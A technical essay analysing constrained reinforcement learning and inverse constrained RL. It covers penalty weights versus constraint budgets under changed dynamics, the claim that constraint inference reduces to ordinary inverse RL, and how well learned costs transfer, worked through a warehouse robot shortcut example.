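A new transition law changes which occupancy measures are possible. This changes the curve of reward against cost, which can then have a different slope at the same budget.

A constraint picks a point on such a curve by its cost, whereas a penalty weight picks one by the curve's slope there. If a policy maximises $J_r-wJ_c$ and has expected cost $k$, no policy with a cost of $k$ or less can earn more reward, because that policy would also score higher on the penalised objective. So a robot with a fixed weight behaves like one with a budget of $k$, and the dynamics determine $k$. In the example without entropy, a weight of 8 amounts to a budget of 0.2 at $p=0.2$ and of zero at $p=0.8$.

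Because $V$ is concave in the budget, its slope never increases as the budget grows. A weight below all the optimal multipliers of the target environment therefore leads to a cost above the budget, and a weight above all of them leads to a cost below it. A cost below the budget does not necessarily mean less reward, as the floor with $p=0.05$ shows.

The multiplier in the example is $4/p$, so its sensitivity to a change in the slip probability depends on the initial value of $p$. A one-percentage-point fall raises the multiplier by about 0.16 at $p=0.5$ and by about 1 at $p=0.2$. The same fall therefore causes a larger error in a weight learned where accidents are already rare.

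Linear programming has standard tools for analyzing how an optimum changes when the problem changes. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses them to bound how much the best achievable reward changes when the agent's starting distribution changes. That change alters only the constants in the balance equations, whereas new dynamics alter the coefficients that multiply the unknown visit frequencies, so the bound does not carry over directly. Even a bound that covered new dynamics would not determine the penalty weight, which depends on the slope of the best reward with respect to the constraint limit.

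In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) produced curves of this kind for larger problems. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight simulated tasks, and plotted return against cost. They read the slope as the return gained per unit of extra allowed cost. In one task, where a simple robot moves around a circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. They found that the optimal multiplier was "highly task-dependent", even though they had rescaled the training updates to give reward and cost equal weight at a multiplier of 1. That rescaling should remove differences that come only from units.

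The curves cannot isolate the effect of the transition law, because the tasks differ in their robots, rewards and costs as well as their dynamics. The curves are also estimates from imperfectly trained agents. For example, the curve for a hopping robot becomes steeper again above a cost of about 300, which the true $V$ cannot do.

The range of useful weights can be narrow even in a single environment. In a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found that a fixed penalty of 1 led to massive constraint costs, while with a penalty of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward. When the range is this narrow, a change in the dynamics that shifts it only slightly could leave a fixed weight outside it.

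### A bound from any safe policy

The slope also has a ceiling, which anyone can calculate from a single safe policy. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. Under strong duality, no policy has a Lagrangian above $V(d,P)$ at the optimal multiplier, and that includes $\bar\pi$:

$$J_r(\bar\pi,P)+\lambda^*\big(d-J_c(\bar\pi,P)\big)\le V(d,P).$$

Rearranging gives

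$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V(d,P)-J_r(\bar\pi,P)}{d-J_c(\bar\pi,P)}.$$

The numerator is the reward the safe policy gives up compared with the best permitted one, and the denominator is the budget it leaves unused. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that any strictly safe policy yields an explicit bound of this kind. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) treats problems that change over time, with a separate bound and multiplier for each episode.

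In the shortcut example without entropy, always taking the detour is a strictly safe policy that earns 6 and leaves the whole budget of 0.1 unused. The bound is (6.8 − 6)/0.1 = 8 at $p=0.5$, (8 − 6)/0.1 = 20 at $p=0.2$ and (6.5 − 6)/0.1 = 5 at $p=0.8$. All three equal the optimal multiplier, because $V$ is a straight line between a budget of zero and a budget of 0.1. At $p=0.05$, $V$ levels off before the budget reaches 0.1, so the true multiplier is 0 while the bound is 40. A poor choice of safe policy also loosens the bound. A robot that stands still and earns nothing would give 68 at the source ($p=0.5$) instead of 8.

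The bound implies that a multiplier can be very large only if every safe policy gives up a lot of reward or the safe policies leave very little of the budget unused. If a designer knows that every target environment contains a policy that leaves at least $\xi$ of the budget unused and earns within $\Delta$ of the best permitted reward, no optimal multiplier in any of them exceeds $\Delta/\xi$. When only the shortcut's slip probability $p$ varies, $\Delta$ is at most 4 and $\xi$ is 0.1, so the limit is 40. A robot with a weight of 41 stays within its budget on every floor, since it takes the shortcut only when $p$ is below 4/41, or about 0.098. However, at $p=0.2$ it earns 6 instead of 8.

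### Hard constraints and vanishing risks

With a budget of zero, no policy can leave part of the budget unused, and the bound no longer applies. The exactness threshold in the shortcut example is $4/p$, so a fixed weight $w$ enforces the ban only while

$$p>\frac{4}{w}.$$

A weight of 40 works down to a slip probability of 0.1, and a weight of 400 works down to 0.01. In the first warehouse, where the detour earned 8, the weight of 5 stops working once the slip probability falls to 0.4. The threshold weight rises as the slip probability falls, but it is zero when that probability is zero, because the ban no longer excludes the shortcut. Under a hard constraint, a weight above the threshold loses no reward, so the only possible error is setting the weight too low.

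*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a more general condition. Any reduction in cost takes priority over any gain in reward if the weight exceeds

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}\,H_\Delta\,P_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $T$ is the number of steps before the cost arrives, $H_\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two cost values and $P_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching a state in the sampled runs. The shortcut example has one step, no discounting and a cost of 1. If the reward at stake, 4, takes the place of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the expression becomes $4/p$.

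Even when every route carries some risk, an agent can try to make failure as unlikely as possible. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that guarantees this. Their formula multiplies the range of rewards per step by $D/C$. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, and the controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. In their four-state example, the agent loses 1 point per step and first chooses whether to move towards the goal or into an unsafe state. Each action has some probability of producing the other's effect. The formula gives a penalty of 2 when this probability is 0, 4 when it is 0.25 and 20 when it is 0.45. At 0.5, the choice makes no difference, so no penalty can make failure less likely.

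Nangue Tasse and colleagues present the formula as the exact dividing line between safe and unsafe behaviour. But for the rewards in their example, comparing the two actions directly puts the line at about 2.3 when the error probability is 0.25, well below 4. The formula more plausibly gives a penalty that is large enough for any rewards within the given range. Guaranteeing safety across that whole range requires a larger penalty when the dynamics are noisier, whereas the shortcut example requires a larger penalty when the floor is safer. Both changes raise the required penalty because they bring the failure probabilities of the two choices closer together, so each unit of penalty does less to separate the choices.

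### One weight for many environments

The order of "for every" and "there is" decides what a penalty can achieve. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, nonnegative costs and at least one policy with zero cost, some finite weight enforces the hard constraint:

$$\text{for every } P \text{ there is a } w \text{ that works.}$$

The designer who carries a weight to unknown environments needs the stronger statement:

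$$\text{there is a } w \text{ that works for every } P.$$

In the shortcut example, no fixed penalty weight keeps the robot off the shortcut on every floor. For any weight $w$ above 2, there is a floor where the shortcut incurs the penalty with probability $p=2/w$. The expected penalty there is 2 points, so the shortcut is worth 8 and the robot takes it.

The stronger statement can hold for a limited set of environments. If the designer knows that the slip probability is either zero or at least 0.05, any weight above 80 enforces the ban on all such floors. For any finite list of environments that meet the conditions above, a weight above the largest of their thresholds is enough. For an infinite family, a single weight is enough only if all the thresholds stay below some common limit, and the thresholds for floors with ever smaller risks do not.

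Experiments on a fixed set of tasks are consistent with this. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts its multiplier during training, up to a cap. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, the cost was more than 13 times the allowed amount with a cap of 2, and under a quarter of the allowed amount with a cap of 5. A cap of 10 lowered the reward in some other tasks, while a cap of 5 worked well across the whole set. Because the multiplier still adapts below the cap, these results are weaker evidence than results with a fixed weight would be, and they don't show which cap would suit a task outside the set.

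A soft constraint also has this problem. The weight of 41 kept the robot within its budget only because the detour carried no risk. If the dynamics change so that the slip probability is 0.09 on the detour and 0.11 on the shortcut, the optimal multiplier is 4/0.02 = 200. A robot with a weight of 41 then always takes the shortcut and exceeds the budget of 0.1.

It exceeds it only slightly, however, and this is no accident. Let $\pi_w$ be the policy that the penalised agent chooses in a target environment $P'$ where some policy meets the constraint. Its penalised reward is at least that of the best permitted policy, which earns $V(d,P')$ at a cost of at most $d$. Therefore

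$$J_c(\pi_w,P')-d\;\le\;\frac{J_r(\pi_w,P')-V(d,P')}{w}.$$

The excess cost is at most the extra reward the agent gains by breaking the constraint, divided by the weight. With a budget of zero and 4 points of reward at stake, a robot with a weight of 400 may break the constraint, but only where the chance of a slip is 1% or less. Every finite weight fails in some environment, but as long as the reward at stake stays limited, the worst failure shrinks inversely with the weight.

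### An error or a different preference

Whether such a failure is a mistake depends on what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose a slip does 8 points of damage. At $p=0.2$, the penalised robot always takes the shortcut, earning 10 points and causing 1.6 points of damage on average, for a net 8.4. The robot that keeps to the budget earns 8 and causes 0.8, for a net 7.2. The penalised robot then makes the better choice on the drier floor, and keeping to the budget loses 1.2 points per trip.

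The soft constraint also looks odd if slips matter because of the damage they cause. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* says optimal multipliers can be seen as conversion factors that merge several rewards into one. Under a budget of 0.1, the conversion factor for a slip is 20 points on one floor, 5 on another and 0 on a third, but someone who pays a fixed repair bill for each slip would give slips the same weight on every floor. A budget may instead represent something else, such as a legal limit on the accident rate or a repair shop that can handle only one robot in ten. The penalty for a slip then ought to rise when each unit of the budget allows more deliveries, just as the price of a scarce resource rises when the resource becomes more productive.

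A hard constraint differs from a fixed penalty in how it treats small risks. A robot with a penalty weight of $w$ accepts any slip probability below $4/w$ in exchange for 4 points. A robot under a ban refuses even a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping, whether it would gain 4 points or 4 million. This refusal seems excessive if a slip means a box on the floor, but if it means that the robot falls on someone, a designer may well prefer the ban, or a much larger weight that they are willing to specify.

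Neither kind of constraint fits standard expected utility theory, in which fixed values for outcomes determine the choice between lotteries. In that theory, a random mixture of two options is never better than both of them. Under the soft constraint, always taking the shortcut is forbidden, but mixing it with the detour is better than always taking the detour. The theory also requires that a gain can outweigh a small enough chance of a bad outcome, which the ban does not allow. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the exact conditions under which maximising a single reward can express a goal. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot express every problem in a class that includes CMDPs. Replacing a constraint with a penalty may therefore change the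 preference being expressed, though these results do not make constraints irrational.

Changing how slippery the floor is can reveal which preference the expert had. An expert who always takes the detour at $p=0.5$ may be obeying a ban, or may be counting a slip as a loss of 9 points. At $p=0.2$, an expert obeying a ban would still take the detour, but one who counts a slip as a 9-point loss would take the shortcut every time, because its expected value would be 8.2 points and the detour's would be 6.

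## The claim that constraint inference is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Someone with demonstrations from only one floor cannot tell a ban on slipping from a large enough penalty, so they may not need to infer a ban. Ordinary IRL could learn the penalty directly, as a correction to the known reward, without solving a constrained problem. A 2024 theorem supports this idea. It builds on an earlier description of constraint inference as a game. The game takes place entirely under the source dynamics, so the notation here leaves out $P$ again.

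### A game with three players

Write $J_f(\pi)$ for the expected total of any function $f$ of states and actions, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. IRL then becomes a contest between a learner, which picks a policy, and an opponent, which picks the reward function under which the expert beats the learner by the most:

$$\min_\pi\max_f\;\big[J_f(\pi_E)-J_f(\pi)\big].$$

A learner that behaves exactly like the expert matches the expert's return under every reward. If it behaves differently, a rich enough class of rewards contains one under which its return is lower than the expert's.

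In 2023, Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, extended this game to constraints. Their learner knows the reward $r$ and tries to earn as much as it can. It may not incur more cost than the expert, whichever cost function $c$ the opponent picks from a class $\mathcal C$. Moving this requirement into the objective with a multiplier gives a game over a cost function, a multiplier and a policy:

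$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_\pi\;\big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big].$$

Kim and colleagues' algorithm has two loops around an ordinary reinforcement learner. For a given cost function, the inner loop trains a policy on $r-\lambda c$, raising $\lambda$ when the policy's cost exceeds the expert's and lowering it when the cost is below the expert's. The outer loop then raises the cost function where the learned policies go and lowers it where the expert goes. They prove that at least one of the resulting cost functions yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert, and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an amount that shrinks with more rounds. They guarantee only the policy's behaviour, not that the algorithm recovers the true constraint.

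In the shortcut example with $p=0.5$ and a ban on slipping, the expert always takes the detour, earns 6 and never slips. Let the opponent charge $k$ per slip. If the learner takes the shortcut with probability $q$, the payoff is

$$6-\big(6+4q-0.5\lambda kq\big)=q\,(0.5\lambda k-4).$$

When $\lambda k$ is below 8, the learner always takes the shortcut and the payoff is negative. When $\lambda k$ is 8 or more, the learner can do no better than the detour, and the payoff is zero, which is the most the other two players can achieve. Only the product $\lambda k$ matters, so a cost of 1 per slip with a multiplier of 8 has the same effect as a cost of 8 with a multiplier of 1. One of the three players therefore looks redundant.

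### Absorbing the multiplier

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into their Theorem 4.1. Suppose the class of cost functions is closed under scaling: if it contains $c$, it also contains $\lambda c$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$. Then the three-player game has the same value as

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\min_\pi\;\big[J_{r-c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-c}(\pi)\big].$$

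The two-player and three-player games have the same value. Fixing $\lambda=1$ in the three-player game gives the two-player game, so the two-player game cannot have a higher value. It cannot have a lower one either, because the class of cost functions contains $\lambda c$ for every pair of $\lambda$ and $c$. In practice, this removes a loop from the algorithm, which solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for each candidate cost function instead of a constrained one.

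The theorem also includes the claim that any solution of the IRL game solves the ICRL game, but under stronger conditions. The set of policies must be compact, and rewards and costs must come from the same class $\mathcal F$ of all weighted sums of $d$ fixed features of states and actions, each with values between 0 and 1. The weights may be negative or arbitrarily large, so $\mathcal F$ is a vector space. The IRL opponent chooses from rewards of the form $r-c$.

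In their Appendix B, Hugessen and colleagues describe each policy by its expected feature totals, a list of $d$ numbers $\psi(\pi)$. With weights $w_r$ for the reward and $w_c$ for the cost, the payoff becomes

$$(w_r-w_c)\cdot\big(\psi(\pi_E)-\psi(\pi)\big),$$

which is linear in the cost weights and linear in the learner's feature totals. In the IRL game the learner moves first and the opponent responds, while in the ICRL game the cost function comes first. Sion's minimax theorem says that this order does not affect the value if the payoff is linear in each side's choice, both sets of choices are convex and one of them is compact. Swapping the order turns the IRL game into the two-player constraint game, and the scaling argument turns that into the three-player game.

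The appendix's proof that the possible feature totals form a convex set needs repair, because it treats that set as the product of the separate features' ranges. A policy cannot choose its features independently. If one feature marks the shortcut and another marks the detour, each can average anything from 0 to 1, but the product of their ranges includes the point (1, 1), which would require the robot to always take both routes. The conclusion still holds with finitely many states and actions, because feature totals are a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures of all policies form a compact convex set. If the policies are restricted, for example to those that a particular neural network can represent, the set of feature totals need not be convex.

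### What counts as a solution

The proof ends by showing that a solution of the IRL game attains the value of the ICRL game. This is a weak result because that value is always zero under the theorem's conditions. The learner can copy the expert, so no cost function can guarantee more than zero. The cost function $c=r$ guarantees zero because it cancels the reward and makes every policy equally good. In the shortcut example, it assigns 10 to the shortcut and 6 to the detour. Even a robot that always takes the shortcut attains the value of the game when paired with this cost function.

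The result is more useful if a solution means a saddle point, which is a policy and a cost function such that neither the learner choosing the policy nor the opponent choosing the cost function gains by changing its own choice. At a saddle point, the learner imitates the expert in the sense that their feature totals are equal. If any total differed, the opponent could keep increasing the weight on that feature and would never reach a best choice.

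The cost function is still undetermined, because the expert's policy with $c=r$ is also a saddle point. If the budget is the expert's total, the constraint $c=r$ forbids the robot from earning more than 6 per trip. A ban on doing better than the expert explains any expert, much as a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour in IRL. The theorem shows that the two inference problems have the same solutions, but some of those solutions are useless in another warehouse.

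The solution an algorithm finds depends partly on features that the theorem leaves out. For example, the algorithm of Hugessen and colleagues uses maximum entropy IRL, while the games in the theorem have no entropy term. With an entropy term, a learner whose reward is cancelled by $c=r$ picks its routes at random. This does not match an expert who always takes the detour, so $c=r$ is no longer a solution.

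Entropy also matters when the constraint is soft. If the expert takes the shortcut on 20% of trips, which is the best policy under a budget of 0.1, the payoff is $(0.2-q)(4-0.5\lambda k)$. The only saddle point has $q=0.2$ and $\lambda k=8$, so solving the game gives both the right policy and the right penalty. But at that penalty every route choice scores the same, so a new agent trained on $r-c$ with the learned cost may always take the shortcut.

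Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. In some CMDPs, every reward function that IRL could return has an optimal policy that violates the constraint. This happens for the same reason as the ties described earlier. The proposition does not apply to learners with an entropy term, because their optimal policy is unique.

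### The missing budget

Hugessen and colleagues include a budget when they define the constrained problem, but neither of the two constraint games contains one. The expert's cost replaces it, because Kim and colleagues require the learner's cost to be no higher than the expert's. This changes nothing for a hard constraint, since the budget and the expert's cost are both zero. When a soft constraint binds, an optimal expert uses the whole budget, so its cost again equals the budget in the source environment.

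The survey by Liu and colleagues writes the same game with an additional term, $-\lambda\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a fixed threshold. The multiplier now also appears outside the product $\lambda c$, so the absorption argument fails. In the slipping example with $\epsilon=0.1$, a cost of 1 per slip and a multiplier of 8 give a payoff of −0.8. A cost of 100 and a multiplier of 0.08 deter slips just as well but give −0.008. If the class of costs is closed under scaling, the opponent can make the threshold term arbitrarily small by raising the cost and lowering the multiplier. The theorem therefore needs a budget that grows in proportion to the cost function, as the expert's own cost does.

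The substitution causes more trouble away from the source, where there may be no expert whose cost can serve as the limit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to set the limit for a new task, even when only the reward changes. They assume that the experts' true cost averages at most zero over tasks and set the limit to zero. Their cost functions range from −1 to 1, so steps with negative cost can offset a harmful step, which makes a limit of zero weaker than a hard constraint on nonnegative costs.

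### Costs without an upper limit

A class that is closed under scaling has no largest cost. Many earlier ICRL methods represent the constraint with a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, so the multiplier is not redundant for them. In the shortcut example without a multiplier, a cost of at most 1 per slip gives a payoff of −3.5 at best, and the robot always takes the shortcut.

Kim and colleagues' guarantees require a compact class of cost functions, so they do not apply to the same cost functions as the absorption argument. Hugessen and colleagues accept this but reply that constraint learning with deep neural networks often falls outside such guarantees.

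Their own basic implementation, IRL-Base, also violates the scaling condition. It clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales rewards by their running mean and variance, in the hope that no larger cost will be needed. Without the rescaling, a cap of 20 per slip would be too low on any floor with a slip probability $p$ below 0.2, because the exactness threshold is $4/p$.

If the learner has an entropy term, the cost needs a limit for another reason. No finite cost keeps the learner off the shortcut entirely, so raising the cost always brings it a little closer to an expert who never takes it. The size of the learned cost then depends on the cap, the regularisation and the length of training as well as on the constraint.

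The more elaborate implementation, IRL-Plus, has no cap. Its output function leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones, which discourages negative costs without ruling them out. The training loss also includes the squared cost of the expert's steps, on the grounds that a safe expert should incur none. This comes closer to the theorem's condition, because doubling the cost of places the expert never visits adds nothing to that term. The term also penalizes $c=r$, which would assign a cost of 6 to the expert's route.

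### One task at a time

The game compares the expert and the learner under a single reward and a single transition law, so the multiplier it absorbs is specific to that pair. This matters even when only the reward changes. Suppose the robot has two tasks on the same floor, with $p=0.5$ and a budget of 0.1. The shortcut earns 4 points more than the detour in one task and 7 points more in the other, and the experts in both tasks take the shortcut on 20% of trips. Without entropy, an expert who randomises is optimal only if both routes score the same. No penalty shared by the two tasks can therefore make both experts optimal, because it would have to lower the shortcut's value by 4 points in one task and 7 points in the other.

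No function can do that. Lindner and colleagues prove the general result in their second proposition, which says that even when both rewards are known, there may be no single penalty that makes both demonstrated policies optimal. Kim and colleagues point out that this does not affect their multi-task method, because it learns one shared cost function but gives each task its own multiplier. In the example, a cost of 1 per slip works with multipliers of 8 and 14. Folding the 8 into the cost function leaves the second task with a multiplier of 1.75, so the cost function cannot absorb both multipliers. (Under a ban, one penalty above 14 per slip would work for both tasks.) Theorem 4.1 covers a single task, where there is only one multiplier to absorb.

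### The experiments

Hugessen and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues: an ant, a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. The constraints are mostly limits on the robot's horizontal position. The first four robots earn reward for the distance they cover in each time step, and the limit blocks the direction they move in more easily. The pendulum earns more reward on the left but must not go too far left. Liu and colleagues trained the experts with the true constraint and, for the standard datasets, discarded every run that violated it.

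The comparison included the benchmark's implementations of two earlier methods, MECL (maximum entropy constraint learning) and GACL (generative adversarial constraint learning). MECL is the Lagrangian method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. GACL is already a form of IRL. It adds the logarithm of a learned safety score to the reward, so a score near zero acts as a very large penalty. Unlike IRL-Base, IRL-Plus penalises cost on the expert's steps instead of clipping, estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the network that estimates cost.

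Each variant trained for 5 million steps with five random seeds. The experimenters measured the violation rate (the share of episodes with at least one violation) and the feasible reward (the reward collected before the first violation). They averaged both measures over the last 50 test episodes and summarised the results across tasks with four statistics, including the mean and median.

IRL-Base had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four statistics. Its feasible reward was generally higher, but not always significantly. IRL-Plus collected significantly more feasible reward than MECL on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Results for individual robots varied widely between seeds. In three of the five tasks, at least one IRL variant clearly beat MECL on feasible reward with a similar violation rate. In the other two, the confidence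 intervals overlapped on both measures.

Replacing the clipping with the squared-cost term brought the largest single improvement. This is consistent with the theorem, since clipping violates its scaling condition. But clipping can also flatten a neural network's gradients and stop it from learning, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Adding only separate networks or only resets did not help, but adding both helped slightly.

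Hugessen and colleagues also trained on half-cheetah data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's runs contained violations, because earlier work had found Lagrangian methods more robust to such data. GACL collected no feasible reward. IRL-Plus and MECL both kept violations near zero, and IRL-Plus earned more than MECL in all three settings, although the difference was significant only at 20%. IRL's earlier weakness on flawed data therefore seems to come from the particular implementation, at least for this robot.

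The IRL variants differ from MECL in more than the multiplier. They trained their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), while MECL used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Hugessen and colleagues tried to remove this difference by running the Lagrangian method with SAC as well. They tested six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps each, and none worked consistently across the tasks. This might mean that the extra loop makes training harder, or that the Lagrangian version needed more tuning. They conclude that some implementations of IRL can compete with ICRL, but say they cannot call IRL strictly better.

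For the reduction itself, this is reasonable evidence that a learner can imitate a constrained expert without a multiplier. The evidence covers position limits that the expert never broke in the main tests, and a missing budget does no harm in that case. Both measures also score the learner's behaviour in the environment that produced the demonstrations, where a wrong cost function can do as well as the right one if it leads to the same behaviour.

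### How many samples each method needs

Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches by the number of samples they require. They call the two-level method inverse reward correction because it learns a correction $\Delta r$ that makes the expert optimal for the reward $r+\Delta r$. In their setting, the learner can query any state and action, and each query returns a next state and an action that the expert would take in that state. The learner uses these samples to estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy, and then estimates the whole set of corrections, or of cost functions, that would explain the expert's behavior. The error is the largest distance from any member of the true or estimated set to the nearest member of the other set.

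With $S$ states, $A$ actions, rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ and a target error of $\varepsilon$, the bounds on the number of samples are, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for reward correction},\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for ICRL}.$$

Yue and colleagues summarise the difference as a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. They attribute it to ICRL's extra step of estimating how much more reward each action would bring than the expert's behaviour. An action that would bring more must be forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have taken it.

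The summary leaves out $\sigma$, which can matter more than the discount factor. $\sigma$ includes the largest possible cost, $C_{\max}$, and has in its denominator the smallest non-zero difference in expected reward between an action and the expert's policy. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=C_{\max}=1$, the ICRL bound is about 93,000 times the other bound if this smallest difference is 0.1, and about 15 times if it is 10, the largest value these rewards allow.

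Both formulas are upper bounds. They give a number of samples that is enough, but a better analysis or algorithm might show that far fewer would do. Proving that ICRL needs more samples than reward correction would require showing that no ICRL method can succeed with as few. Yue and colleagues do not show this, although they say their findings confirm that reward correction has the lower sample complexity. The two formulas also measure different errors, one in corrections and the other in costs. The ICRL bound assumes either a hard constraint or a deterministic expert, which excludes the expert who takes the shortcut on 20% of trips.

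In the paper's four gridworlds, which are small mazes with forbidden cells, reward correction converged in fewer iterations than ICRL in the source environment. Together with the robot experiments, this makes it plausible that the two-level method is easier to train, but how much easier in general is unknown.

### What to do with the learned cost

Hugessen and colleagues use IRL to find the cost function, but despite the equivalence, they would return to constrained reinforcement learning for a new task rather than use the learned penalty in place of the constraint. They write that the learned function "can be transferred as a constraint in a constrained MDP", and that solving the new problem "will require scaling the learned constraint by a new Lagrangian term".

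Suppose IRL on the floor with $p=0.5$ has learned a cost of 8 per slip from the expert with a budget of 0.1. That expert slips on one trip in ten, so its learned cost averages 0.8 per trip, and this becomes the budget. On the drier floor with $p=0.2$, a budget of 0.8 allows the shortcut on half of the trips, as the original constraint does. The corresponding multiplier is 2.5, so the total penalty is 20 per slip, the optimal weight found earlier for that floor. Using the learned cost as a plain penalty is equivalent to setting the multiplier to 1, and the robot then always takes the shortcut and incurs twice the permitted cost.

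Objections to the fixed penalty therefore do not refute Hugessen and colleagues' position on transfer. This includes the transfer tests by Yue and colleagues, which add an unchanged correction to the target reward. However, Hugessen and colleagues ran no transfer experiment. They base their claim that nothing is lost in transfer on the learned function being equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the one ICRL would find.

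Liu and colleagues raise a different objection in their survey. IRL returns $r-\lambda^*c$, and extracting $c$ requires the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Finding $\lambda^*$ means solving the constrained problem that IRL was supposed to avoid, so they doubt that this route is simpler than learning the constraint directly. But $\lambda^*$ is needed only to recover the cost in its original units. For a ban, any positive cost marks a forbidden step equally well. For a soft constraint, the expert's average learned cost provides a budget in matching units, as the 0.8 did above. The objection does apply when the budget for the new environment comes from outside, for example from a regulator who allows one slip in twenty trips. Converting that limit into a budget of 0.4 requires knowing that one slip corresponds to 8 learned units.

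## Whether the learned penalty is the constraint times a number

The conversion from 8 learned units per slip to a budget of 0.8 worked because the learned term was exactly the true cost multiplied by 8. In a problem with a single state, entropy-regularised IRL returns the cost times a number. With more states, it can assign part of the penalty to other states and actions and still explain the same behaviour. A designer who reuses the result as a constraint may then constrain something other than the true cost.

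### One state and two actions

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of ICRL. They take the constraints as known and ask which rewards explain the expert's behavior. In their Example 4.4, which is useful for both problems, an agent repeatedly chooses between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 2, and may take the second at most 75% of the time. Its objective includes an entropy term with a temperature of 1. Without the cap, it would take the second action 88% of the time, so the cap binds and it takes that action 75% of the time.

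A learner that ignores the cap sees an agent pick the second action three times as often as the first. At a temperature of 1, this ratio implies a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Someone who knows that the true gap is 2 subtracts it from 1.10 and gets a correction of −0.90 on the second action. The optimal multiplier solves $2-\lambda=\ln 3$, so it is about 0.90. Since the cost is 1 for the second action and 0 for the first, the correction is minus the cost times the multiplier.

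Now lower the cap to 60%. The agent picks the second action 1.5 times as often as the first, the apparent gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the penalty rises to 1.59. With a cap of 90%, the agent never reaches the limit, so the penalty is zero and the learner finds no constraint at all. For a reward gap $g$, a temperature $\beta$ and a binding cap $b$,

$$\lambda^*=g-\beta\ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

The cost function is the same in every case, but the number that multiplies it depends on the cap, the reward and the temperature. An agent that keeps the penalty of 0.90 when the cap is 60% still takes the second action 75% of the time.

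Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the example differently, to show that someone who knows the cap but not the reward can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10. A gap of 2 or of 200 would lead to the same 75%, because the cap stops the agent from going any further. A learner that ignores the cap always infers a gap of 1.10, so it cannot recover the true gap of 2. In ICRL the reward is known, which removes this ambiguity but leaves a different one.

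### Moving the penalty from the slip to the crossing

With one state, potential shaping can only add the same constant to both actions. With several states it can do more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that lead to a given policy under entropy regularisation. For an unconstrained expert, they are the true reward plus any shaping term. By Proposition 3.4, a constrained expert behaves like an unconstrained one with the reward $r-\lambda^*c$. Combining the two results and subtracting the known reward gives the correction that IRL can recover:

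$$\Delta r(s,a)=-\lambda^*c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ adds one free number per state, which no amount of data from the source environment can determine. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why. Shaping and positive scaling of the reward correspond exactly to shifting and scaling each trajectory's return, and adding the same amount to the return of every trajectory from a given start does not change any choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, where the reward can also vary freely at states and actions that the expert never visits.

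The shortcut example shows how much the free numbers can matter. In the version with entropy at a temperature of 1, the source slip probability is 0.5, the expert takes the shortcut on 20% of trips, and the optimal multiplier is about 10.8. Without shaping, the correction subtracts 10.8 in the slipped state. Suppose instead that the slipped state has a potential of −10.8 and every other state has a potential of zero. Ignoring discounting, the shaping term then adds 10.8 in the slipped state, which cancels the penalty there, and subtracts 0.5 × 10.8 = 5.4 from the decision to cross, so the whole penalty moves from slipping to crossing. The two corrections give the same policy in the source environment because both subtract an average of 5.4 points per crossing.

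On other floors they give different policies:

| Slip probability | Best share of shortcuts within the budget | Share with 10.8 per slip | Share with 5.4 per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 1% | 20% |

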